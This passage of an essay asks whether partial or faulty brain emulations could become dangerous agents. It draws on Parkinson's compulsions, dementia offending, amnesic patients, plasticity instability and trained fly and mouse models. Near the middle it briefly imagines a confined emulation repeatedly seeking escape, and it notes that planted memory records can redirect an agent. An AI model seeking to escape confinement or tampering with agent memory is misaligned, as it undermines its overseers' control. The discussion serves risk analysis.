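The people described so far do too little or act in a disorganised way. Some patients on dopamine agonists fit the danger argument better, because they energetically pursue the wrong goal. Doctors first reported compulsive gambling in connection with dopamine treatment for Parkinson's disease in 2000. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the rate of compulsive gambling among people with Parkinson's at 1.7 to 6.1 per cent, compared with a lifetime rate of 0.9 to 2.5 per cent in the general public.

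Besides gambling, these compulsions can involve sex, shopping and food. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives rates for all of them together that range from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent of Parkinson's patients, so wide a range that the studies it covers must have counted differently. The largest single study, of 3,090 patients, is probably more useful. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found at least one of these compulsions in 17 per cent of the patients taking a dopamine agonist and 7 per cent of those who were not.

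The toy rule gives this result when dopamine is too high. At a dopamine level of 3, an outcome worth only 2 gives a product of 6, which exceeds an effort of 4, so the person acts on something that would not normally be worth the trouble. The rule does not explain why one patient gambles while another shops. It also treats dopamine as a single level, when the brain has different levels in different places. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the upper part of the striatum, which matters most for movement, before the lower part, which matters more for reward. A dose that restores movement may therefore overdose the reward circuits. In an emulation with one brain-wide dopamine setting, there might likewise be no value that suits every region.

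The drug probably acts on existing tendencies. People who develop compulsive gambling on it are more likely to have been impulsive and to have a personal or family history of addiction. But people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being cautious, punctual and rigid, so the change can be large.

Compulsive gambling can involve real planning. The diagnostic signs listed in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* include preoccupation with gambling, betting larger and larger sums, and lying about it. Someone who hides debts from a spouse for months has to remember what they have said, foresee what the spouse might discover, and find new sources of money. This is flexible, long-term pursuit of a goal, and it is evidence that one wrong chemical setting can redirect a competent agent without disabling it. Not every case involves such planning, since the diagnosis requires only some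 of the signs, and the prevalence studies count diagnoses without measuring planning.

The same drugs can also produce behaviour with no goal. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes punding, in which patients keep repeating a purposeless activity, and the hoarding of things such as used gloves. Too much dopamine seems to give some people a new goal and others only a stuck habit, and nobody could predict which would happen in an emulation.

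### Offending in frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and its behavioural form changes a person's conduct before it seriously affects memory. In 2015 Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at an American memory clinic for criminal behaviour that had begun during their illness. They found it in 37 per cent of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and 8 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Criminal behaviour was among the first symptoms in 14 per cent of the frontotemporal group and 2 per cent of the Alzheimer's group.

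A second study, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, found a similar result in 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses were more certain because pathologists had confirmed them from brain tissue. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* gives offending rates, apparently from this group, of 42 per cent for frontotemporal dementia and 15 per cent for Alzheimer's. Offenders with frontotemporal dementia were also more likely to repeat the offence than those with Alzheimer's (82 per cent compared with 53 per cent).

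Most of these acts look impulsive. In the American study the common ones were theft, traffic violations, unwanted sexual advances, trespassing and urinating in public, and 6 per cent of patients with the behavioural form had been violent. A person can do any of these within minutes of thinking of it, without a plan. Theft could be an exception, but neither study measured how much planning it involved. The high rate of repetition could come from a settled aim, or equally from poor restraint in someone who walks past the same shop every day. Comparing bias with variance would not distinguish these explanations, since the behaviour would count as coherent under either.

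Loring and Meador also describe two people whose frontal lobes were injured in infancy, and these cases leave the same doubt. As adults, both stole and assaulted people. One planned his petty thefts, but he also lied often for no apparent reason, and much of what the two did seemed impulsive rather than aimed at anything.

The timing of offences in dementia is evidence against sustained scheming. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis, finds that offending is more frequent than in the general population early in the disease, before diagnosis, and then declines. Care and supervision may account for some of the decline, but the disease also takes away initiative. *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports that relatives of people with the behavioural form often complain that the patient just sits around the house when left alone. Some patients develop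 akinetic mutism in the late stages.

A project building an emulation might pass through similar states in the opposite order, first inert, then active but badly restrained, then competent. Nobody knows whether it would, because building a brain may not simply reverse the way a disease damages a complete one. If it did, the badly restrained stage would come late, when most of the copy was already good. Compulsive gamblers also suggest that poor restraint can occur in a mostly intact brain, since apart from the effects of the disease and the drug, their brains are whole and hold decades of learning.

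That stage might still be easy to reach by accident. If an emulation sat idle, its team would have good reason to turn up its simulated dopamine until it did something. Neurologists do much the same with Parkinson's patients, and a noticeable minority of those patients develop new compulsions, even though their doctors can ask them how they feel.

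## Learning and memory over hours and days

A reminder every few minutes can keep an emulation from losing its goal, but the emulation also has to remember what it has already tried. Brains store that information mostly by changing the connections between neurons. Many proposed emulations would copy the neurons' fast electrical signals but keep every connection at the strength taken from the scan, as the fly model that responds to sugar does.

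### From milliseconds to a lifetime

Most of the times in the table come from Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*.

| Change | What sets it off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | Enough input at once | About a millisecond |
| Short-term synaptic change | A few spikes in quick succession | A few hundred milliseconds |
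| Lasting synaptic change | Seconds to minutes of joint activity | Hours or more |
| Consolidation, which involves gene regulation | About an hour after a strong enough change | Days, possibly a lifetime |

A person who repeats a phone number until they can write it down relies mainly on the first two rows, because neurons can keep a signal circulating without any lasting change. Remembering the number after lunch requires the third row, and remembering it next week requires the fourth, in which cells switch on genes and build new proteins. In the 1960s Bernard Agranoff taught goldfish to swim over a barrier to avoid a shock. Right after training, he injected some of the fish with a drug that blocks protein production, and days later they had forgotten the lesson. Fish that got the injection an hour after training remembered it. An emulation with lasting synaptic change but no gene regulation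 might therefore work well all morning but forget by the next day what it had learned.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, or not at all. Partial emulations could fall anywhere on this scale, but the debate most often concerns those that reproduce only the brain's electrical activity.

### The thirty-second person

Some people favour an electrical-only emulation because it might be safer. They think the brain's learning algorithms, which are the dangerous part, are in slow molecular processes, while everything important in a large brain happens through fast signals. If they are right, a project could emulate a person without revealing to AI developers how brains learn.

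The post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* rejects this plan. It argues that such an emulation might be accurate for one second or thirty, but not for ten minutes, ten hours or ten days. Without the slower processes, it would not learn or form new concepts or long-term memories, and in the post's view it would not really think. A "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as modern language models, which already exist. The post acknowledges that it could be wrong, in part because an emulation without learning may turn out to be both useful and fairly easy to make.

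One participant in the discussion below the post guessed how long each copy would need to stay accurate for many copies to "save the world" within five years by passing parts of the problem to one another. The participant was very sceptical of two minutes, still sceptical of thirty minutes, found five or ten hours just about plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. They also thought the question combined too many other questions to have a useful answer.

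The post conflates how long an emulation can match the person it came from with how long it can act as an agent. An emulation that forgets everything after a minute soon stops matching that person, who would have remembered, but it could still be an agent during that minute and the next. Evidence from people with severe amnesia can help to answer whether it could think without forming memories.

### Two men without new memories

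In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison (H.M.), a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. From then on he forgot almost everything that happened to him, but he did not become less intelligent. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years after it. The increase may be partly because he had fewer seizures. He scored 64 on a memory scale with an average of 100.

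H.M. also did well on a test in which the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number and the examiner changes the correct rule without announcing it. Completing it takes six runs of ten correct cards, or at least 60 cards in total. In 1962 H.M. needed 84. He abandoned each old rule so readily that Milner and colleagues think his amnesia helped him. When he had finished, he believed he had used the same rule throughout. K.M., the man whose conduct improved after surgeons removed part of his frontal lobes, remembered faces almost perfectly but kept sorting by rules that no longer worked.

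So he could pursue a goal and adjust to the results of his actions, at least while the task was in front of him. How long he could do this without help depended on distraction as well as time. He could match a wire shape by touch immediately, but after more than 30 seconds he was guessing, according to a thesis by Corsi. He could remember words and numbers for longer because he could repeat them to himself. The Week's *What it's like to live with amnesia* describes how Brenda Milner asked him to remember the numbers five, eight and four, then left the room for twenty minutes. He still remembered them when she came back.

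H.M. also kept his older wants. After his father died, he rushed out of the house in anger because some guns he had prized for years were missing. An uncle had claimed them, and H.M. calmed down once they were back in his room. New concerns faded much faster. In 1966 he travelled to Boston while his mother was in hospital, and on the way he kept saying that something might be wrong with one of his parents. By the next day, both the worry and the reason for it were gone. An emulation with frozen connections might likewise keep the original person's long-standing desires indefinitely, but it would lose any new intention within minutes.

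Kent Cochrane, or K.C., lost even more after a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could not recall a single event from his life, although he still knew facts about the world. When asked what he would do the next day, he said his mind was blank. Yet in 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues reported that he chose between a small sum of money soon and a larger one later much as healthy people do, so he could evidently weigh future outcomes without being able to picture them.

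Memory does matter for devaluation tests, which psychologists use to identify goals. A rat that has just eaten its fill of a food stops working for it. In 1998, Paul Rozin and colleagues offered two other men with severe amnesia a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both ate it, and they usually started on a third. They did not seem to value the meal any less. An emulation might likewise fail a devaluation test because it had forgotten the event that made the reward less valuable.

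H.M. and K.C. are imperfect analogies for a frozen emulation. H.M.'s remaining connections could still change. He learned new motor skills, could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after his operation, and knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated. A frozen emulation would learn none of this. Such patients' other abilities may also have been less intact than is usually thought. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* says only that they "initially seemed" intact. Still, both men reasoned and made choices for decades without forming ordinary new memories, which is good evidence against the claim that a mind needs lasting memory to think at all.

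### Living by notes

In the experiments reported in *Sparing of short-term memory in an amnesic patient* (Wickelgren, 1968), H.M. listened to lists of digits with a card in front of him that read "Did the last number appear earlier in the list?" With the card there, he did not have to remember the task. Engineers could give an emulation a much larger set of notes, or restart it from a saved state every few minutes and give each new run the previous run's notes.

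The cost is reading time. If an emulation can work for T minutes before it forgets, and needs r minutes to read its notes, then

share of time left for work = 1 − r / T

If reading the notes takes 45 seconds, a span of one minute leaves a quarter of the time for work, and a span of ten minutes leaves more than 92 per cent. But the notes grow with the project, and progress stops once reading them takes the whole span.

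*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that came close to this with ordinary people. In 2018, 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each starting from the previous player's notes and code. Most players would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Together they worked for 48 hours and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained until the last of 41 players because nobody had time to find it. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading. Turns went better when the notes ended with a small, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

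Goldhaber and Evans ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and many problems got only a few turns. A restarted emulation would have the advantage of reading notes by someone who thought exactly as it did, but unlike the programmers, a frozen emulation could not get better at relay with practice. Someone in the discussion of the harmfulness post suggested saving a copy of the emulation after its first eight hours on a problem and starting every later run from that copy. This would only help an emulation that could learn over those eight hours, because a frozen one would start each run remembering only the last minute or so of them.

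AI agents built on language models now routinely rely on notes. Most run with fixed weights because continual retraining is costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). That paper presents a system that keeps a library of skills outside the model. The agent looks up a relevant skill, tries it, and rewrites the entry based on the result, so its behaviour changes although its weights do not. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), agents with external memory keep track of a user's preferences over weeks of dialogue and carry the context of a software project from one session to the next. The claim that a partial emulation would be "no more useful than a language model" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

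*ActiveMem* (2026) points out that when these agents keep full logs, the logs fill the available space and make important information hard to find, while summaries lose the details of how to do things. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, finds that agents are coherent over short stretches but accumulate errors over long ones and depart from their overall objectives. Forgetting may not be the main cause. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then spiralled into irrelevant behaviour, but these breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's working space filled up. Later models, whose weights are just as fixed, have run the business far more profitably.

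A frozen emulation would find notes much harder to use than a language model does. A language model's working space can exceed a million tokens, very roughly 750,000 words, all available at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much, and an emulation with H.M.'s memory would forget the first page before finishing the second. Engineers could divide a task into one-minute pieces, as the best relay players did, but then the engineers or their software would do most of the planning.

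Anyone who could edit a forgetful emulation's notes could change its projects, and anyone who could read them would see any plan it had written down. Researchers have shown that false records planted in an agent's memory can change what it does later, a problem that *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) discusses. Relying on notes makes long schemes difficult, but some kinds of persistence would still be possible. An emulation that hated being confined would hate it again after each restart, and if it could think of a way out within one span, it would not need to remember having thought of it before.

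### Learning that runs away

The obvious remedy for a forgetful emulation is to let its connections change. The best-known rule for this comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. In its simplest form:

change in strength = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity

This lets a network link things that occur together, but a stronger connection also makes the receiver fire more, which strengthens the connection further. If the sender's activity stays at 1, the receiver's activity equals the strength of the connection, and the learning rate is 1 per cent per second, the connection becomes 1.8 times as strong after a minute and about 390 times as strong after ten minutes.

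Theorists usually add a term that limits how strong connections can grow. In a rule published by Erkki Oja in 1982, every connection onto a cell also weakens in proportion to its own strength and to the square of the cell's activity. In the same example, the strength then settles at 1, because it shrinks when above 1 and grows when below. The limit works because it depends on the cell's current activity. When Zenke and Gerstner made it depend instead on average activity over a period longer than the learning took, the cell's firing swung up and down.

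Hebbian changes can begin within seconds, but the mechanisms that biologists have measured restraining them, such as homeostatic plasticity, take hours or days. *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) compares the problem of controlling fast changes with slow feedback to balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the paper's simulation, a controller that averaged its observations over 10 milliseconds kept the pole upright. When it averaged over 200 milliseconds the pole swayed, and at 300 it fell.

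Zenke and Gerstner also describe a network of 25,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that fired at a steady, low rate until the researchers switched on a realistic learning rule for its excitatory connections. They tried one homeostatic mechanism that worked over three minutes and another that worked over an hour, but with either one, activity grew out of control within 10 to 20 seconds. An earlier study, *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (2013), had concluded that homeostasis must detect changes in firing within seconds to minutes. Zenke and Gerstner think any exact figure could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not by 100, so most known forms of homeostasis would still be too slow.

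Living brains learn without becoming unstable, so the models must be missing something. Perhaps connections change more slowly in a living brain than in the brain slices where researchers measured them, although the hippocampus has to record single events quickly. Zenke and colleagues think it more likely that brains have faster stabilizing mechanisms that nobody has identified. Their candidates include inhibition, competition between the connections onto a cell, and chemical signals such as nitric oxide. With a suitable combination of mechanisms, one of their model networks was still stable after more than half an hour, and groups of its neurons stayed active after the stimulus had gone, as in working memory.

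A project that faithfully copied the known forms of plasticity could therefore produce an emulation that worked until someone switched on its learning. That failure would at least be obvious, and engineers could restore the saved state. They could also add a safeguard that brains seem to lack, such as a program that rescales each cell's connections every second to keep their total strength constant.

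Stability of that sort can weaken memories. For example, suppose a cell has ten inputs of strength 1 and the program holds their total at 10. When an experience adds 1 to one input, the program scales every input by 10/11. After ten experiences that strengthen other inputs, an old connection has 39 per cent of its original strength, though the cell's total input has not changed. Zenke and colleagues describe a related problem with some learning rules that are stable by design, in which ordinary background activity quickly erases what the connections had stored. An emulation with this fault could appear normal on every measure of firing while losing the original person's memories.

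### Disorder or a different agent

Runaway firing and erased memories are both forms of drift into disorder. The harmfulness post gives more weight to the risk that an emulation stays organised while it turns into something else. It describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a human for thirty seconds but slowly diverges because engineers have filled the gaps in its learning with artificial algorithms, becoming a more and more alien general intelligence. This possibility matters more for the danger argument, since a disordered emulation cannot follow a plan.

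The evidence for drift into disorder is fairly direct, because researchers have observed it in simulated networks. But those networks had no body and no tasks, so nobody knows how far behaviour would deteriorate before someone noticed. The best evidence for drift into a different agent comes from people. The patients who began gambling compulsively while taking dopamine drugs changed what they pursued and stayed organised enough to hide their gambling. Dopamine also affects learning, and addiction may be a case in which a fault in learning produces a new, stable goal.

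In 2004 David Redish proposed a model of how this could work. Normally, the brain compares each reward with what it expected and adjusts the expectation by part of the difference. If a reward is worth 2 and the adjustment is a tenth of the difference, the expected value levels off at 2. Redish suggested that drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, so the brain registers a better-than-expected outcome every time. If the registered difference never falls below 1, the expected value rises by at least 0.1 with each dose and passes 10 within about a hundred doses, far above anything else in the person's life. A 2007 experiment on rats contradicted one prediction of this model, so the model is at best part of the explanation.

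The form of an error in the learning signal matters as much as its size. If the signal were always 1 too high, the emulation would settle on values that were all 1 too high, so its preferences would stay the same. If the signal could never fall below 1, the emulation would come to value most whatever it did most often. Two copies of the same emulation could then come to value different things most because of chance events on their first day.

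Drift can also make an emulation less able to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that standard artificial networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on one task after another. After 2,000 image-recognition tasks, the networks learned new ones about as well as a far simpler model. An emulation with this fault would learn at first but end up much like a frozen one.

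Monitoring the neurons would not show which kind of drift was occurring, because neural activity drifts in healthy brains too. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the cortex of mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze. Over a few weeks, many neurons changed which part of the task they responded to, while the mice performed as well as before. A better test would be to start ten copies of the emulation from one saved state, run each for a week with different random noise, and test what they pursue. If each copy behaves inconsistently from one hour to the next, the drift is towards disorder. If each is consistent but the ten pursue different goals, chance events are determining those goals. If all ten have moved to the same new goal, the fault is systematic.

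Nobody has run a brain emulation that learns for days, so we can only guess how common each outcome would be. A cautious team could avoid most drift by restoring the saved state every evening, but the emulation would then rely on notes like an amnesiac, though its memory would last a day instead of a minute. It could do a good deal of work in a day, and the team would have a strong incentive to wait longer between restores.

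## Training a faulty emulation until it works

Engineers would try to train a silent or convulsing emulation until it worked. This is the main objection to the view that partial emulations would be harmless because they would break. But it doesn't settle what kind of system the training would produce. If most of the working emulation's skill came from the training rather than from the copied brain, its capability would be weak evidence that agency survives poor copying.

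### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | What the engineers change | What they aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning global parameters | A few settings that affect every cell | Typical brain activity |
| Fitting to recordings | Settings of cell types, cells or connections | The recorded activity of real neurons |
| Training on tasks | The same settings | A high score |
| Adding a trained controller | A new artificial network beside the copy | A high score or lifelike movement |

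Global tuning, such as adjusting calcium and a background current in the rat cortex model, changes the copy least, but it cannot correct errors in particular pathways.

Fitting an emulation to recordings requires a living brain, or recordings from similar brains. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* contrasts this data-driven approach with a task-driven one, which borrows from networks trained on other visual tasks, and reports that the leading predictive model for mice was data-driven. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes teams investing tens of millions of dollars in large artificial networks trained on brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026. These networks need not copy any of the brain's wiring, so they are closer to simulations than emulations.

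Task training needs only a way to score the result. In gradient descent, a program calculates whether a small increase in each setting would raise or lower the error, moves every setting slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. When engineers can give only an overall reward, they use reinforcement learning, which finds improvements by trial and error. In the last kind of repair, engineers leave the brain model unchanged and train only an artificial network placed between the model and its body.

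Each method corrects only the errors that affect its target. Suppose an emulation has 100 uncertain settings, and its score depends on 10 independent combinations of them. Training will correct those 10. Errors in the other 90 independent combinations don't affect the score, so they persist or drift however long the training lasts. Those 90 could include whatever made the original person patient or kind, if the task never required either trait.

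### A patch of mouse cortex learns five tasks

Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, measured how much training can improve a model built from brain data. They gave five visual tasks to a model of mouse primary visual cortex that Billeh and colleagues had published in 2020, with 51,978 neurons of 111 kinds. The tasks were judging the tilt of a striped pattern, recognising handwritten digits, noticing changes in photographs, noticing changes in striped patterns, and remembering whether more cues had appeared on the left or the right.

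For each possible answer, the researchers picked a group of 30 cells in one of the cortex's output layers. The group that fired most determined the model's answer. The researchers also tried readouts, which are trained units that take a weighted sum of many neurons' activity.

| What the researchers trained | Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Small groups of output cells | About 42% (chance) |
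| Readouts only | Small groups of output cells | 54% |
| Readouts only | All neurons | 87% |
| Connections in the model | Small groups of output cells | 94% |
| Connections and readouts | All neurons | 98% |

The model as built could not do any of the tasks, although its firing was fairly realistic. When Chen and colleagues left its connections unchanged and trained readouts from all its neurons, accuracy reached 87 per cent. No cell in a real cortex receives input from every neuron in such a patch, and they avoided these readouts in their main experiments because they can hide how little the network itself contributes.

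Training could not add or delete the copy's connections or switch them between excitation and inhibition, but it changed their strengths a great deal. The median inhibitory strength grew 160-fold, from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamperes, and the median excitatory strength fell by about 30 per cent. Starting from strengths based on data only sped up the training, since a model that started from random strengths did much worse after five rounds but eventually became just as accurate.

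The layout of the connections had a more lasting effect. In the real layout, most connections join nearby cells. A version with the same number of connections placed at random learned far more slowly and never became as accurate. So the copied part did help, even though it was useless before training.

The trained model also outscored mice. It judged tilt correctly 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for mice in a similar experiment, and noticed changes in striped patterns 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the mice. The comparison is not quite fair, because the mice faced longer delays. Still, the training rewarded correct answers, and a faithful copy of a mouse would presumably have made the same mistakes as a mouse.

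### Eon's embodied fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed on 10 March and made more modest claims.

The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain, and Philip Shiu himself worked on the project. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had already published. The two exchange signals in a loop:

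1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One type sets forward speed, two types steer and others start grooming. For feeding, the software reads MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis.
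4. Controllers turn these commands into 15 milliseconds of movement. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The walking controllers could already make the simulated fly walk, because their makers had trained them to imitate real flies. The brain model sets a rough direction and speed, and the controllers convert these into movements of the six legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each sensation drives its neurons and how sharply each steering neuron turns the body. Activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model also enters the brain model, but Eon calls it "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

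Eon Systems compares the few descending neurons in its model to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict roughly where the car will go. It also lists many limits. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and its 15-millisecond time step may be too slow for some behaviour. The company says its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

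Critics objected that viewers would credit the brain with behaviour that the body produces. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body that can already balance and walk will take steps even when the brain's signal is noisy. If the brain model sends a forward command that is 30 per cent too strong, the fly walks a little too fast, but its legs stay coordinated. If the brain had to control each leg joint itself, errors of 30 per cent in different directions would probably make the fly stumble. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also points out that there may be only one sensible action at a time in the virtual world. Three rules (groom when dusty, eat when touching food, otherwise walk towards the taste) could probably produce a similar video.

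The copied wiring still contributes to the behavior, for example by carrying the signal from the sugar neurons to MN9. The copy's activity determines which of a few actions the trained controllers carry out.

The quality of the copy's choices is harder to judge. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. According to the article, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon itself mentions imitation and hand-chosen settings. Shiu told the magazine that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

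### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), a deliberately absurd version of the same idea. It connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly.

The researchers used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, without changing any connections. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that normally detects a smell might receive the angle of a knee. An artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the decoder until the fly walked very much like a real one.

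Brunton and colleagues conclude that nothing about worms or flies can be learned from the exercise. They think the worm's wiring only supplies varied activity for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would work equally well. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes this general method, called reservoir computing, in which the looped network stays fixed or nearly fixed and most of the learning happens in the connections that read out its activity.

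This works because of simple algebra. Suppose that the activity of 100 neurons follows 100 curves during one stride, and that no curve is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity can then reproduce any movement measured at 100 moments, whatever the neurons did in the original animal. Noise makes real fits less exact, but walking is mostly one stride repeated, and the sphinx's decoder was more flexible than a weighted sum.

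A decoder of this kind needs activity that varies with the situation. It could do nothing with a silent brain and very little with a seizure in which all the neurons fire together. Engineers would therefore have to get the network into a working range, probably by global tuning, before a decoder could make its disorderly signals useful.

*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 and assessed the evidence for its basic claim as solid. The three reviewers also identified a serious gap: Brunton and colleagues never ran the random network. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Without that comparison, the claim that random wiring would do equally well is a plausible guess.

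Two reviewers suggested that the worm's wiring might be helping. Worms wriggle rhythmically and flies step rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm from the worm. One reviewer suspected that the result would not extend far beyond rhythmic behaviour, and that it would be harder to make a worm's connectome navigate by sight or act as a compass. The same reviewer asked how anyone would have known the model was meaningless if the brain had come from a fly and the sensors had been connected correctly.

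### When the real wiring beats its substitutes

Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the kind of comparison that the reviewers wanted, though in a different model. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), they used an adult fly's connectome as the fixed wiring of an artificial network called FlyGM. Almost everything else in the network was trainable, including the rule for how each neuron responds, a set of numbers describing each neuron, and the networks that connect the brain to the body.

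FlyGM first learned to copy the actions of an ordinary artificial network that could already control the virtual fly. Reinforcement learning then improved its performance. The researchers trained several other networks the same way and measured how far each fly's orientation strayed from its target. The sharp turn in the table was just over one full rotation a second.

| Network | Walking straight (2 cm/s) | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
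|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 6.4° | 8.3° |
| Fly connectome, all connections equally strong | 4.9° | 6.9° | 11.0° |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8° | 9.7° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 8.9° | 13.9° |
| Random wiring | 12.1° | 17.5° | 125.4° |

The shuffled version kept the number of connections into and out of each neuron but changed which neurons they joined. FlyGM beat it in every condition and learned faster. However, the shuffled and random networks had connections of equal strength, whereas FlyGM used the real synapse counts, with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison. There, the advantage is intact for straight walking but roughly halved for the sharp turn, from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

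The randomly wired fly walked straight with an error of 12 degrees but failed completely at sharp turns. A separate network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons without the fly's wiring fell over at the start of the same turn, with an error of 126 degrees, so the randomly wired fly was probably falling too. This fits the reviewer's suspicion that steady walking is an easy test. It also suggests Brunton and colleagues' claim about random networks may hold for simple walking but not for harder movements.

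FlyGM differs too much from the fly's brain to count as a faithful copy with a little added training. Its neurons do not fire spikes, and Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory. The same change disrupted the response to bitter tastes in Shiu and colleagues' model, which was untrained. If glutamate mostly inhibits in the fly's brain, then training produced a network that controls walking, turning and flight even though many of its connections have the wrong sign.

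### Finding out whose competence it is

A direct test is to replace the copied part and retrain everything else. Suppose a repaired emulation scores 90 on some task, the same system with its brain wiring shuffled scores 85, and a system with no brain model scores 20. The copied wiring then accounts for 5 of the 70 points gained over the system with no brain model. The engineers must retrain the shuffled version as thoroughly as the original, since Liu has shown how easily settings tuned for the real wiring can put other wirings at a disadvantage. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx points to a control of this kind.

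Testing a trained emulation in a new situation can also show what the training has done. In September 2026 a programmer released a video in which a model based on a fly connectome appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that, according to the programmer, the model was overtrained on one music track and could not handle others. It made little use of what it saw. Mineault adds that when a demonstration relies on a very flexible trained policy, "the connectome is beside the point".

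Neither test shows whether the model works internally like the brain it came from. To check this, Linssen and Koene recommend comparing the two at several levels. They list measures of network activity, such as firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between cells and responses to stimulation, as well as tests of memory, planning, language and personal recollection. The results should measure how closely the emulation matches the original, so a higher score is not always better. If the original person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Training the emulation to read fluently would make it more capable but less like the original.

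A person's characteristic mistakes may be better evidence of copying than an emulation's successes, because training for success tends to remove those mistakes. The engineers would have to keep some tests out of the training, since a model fitted to a person's known mistakes could reproduce those and nothing else about the person. Linssen and Koene regard a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means for an emulation.

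Correspondence also doesn't establish agency, since a poor match to the original person could be a capable agent and a good match to a sleeping brain would not be one. To find out whether the repaired system has goals and where they come from, experimenters could combine the replacement test with devaluation. They would spoil an outcome and check whether the system stops pursuing it. If it does, they would shuffle the copied brain, retrain the system, and repeat the devaluation test. If the system still passed, its goal-directedness would come from the training.

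None of these virtual flies is likely to pass even the first part. Eon's fly does not learn from outcomes. FlyGM receives its goal from outside. In its standard walking setup, 455 of the 741 numbers describing the fly's situation at each step specify the path and orientation it should follow. Reinforcement learning does not by itself change this, because it strengthens whatever actions earned reward during training. Once the engineers freeze the network, the fly may keep producing those actions after the outcome has lost its value, as an overtrained rat does.

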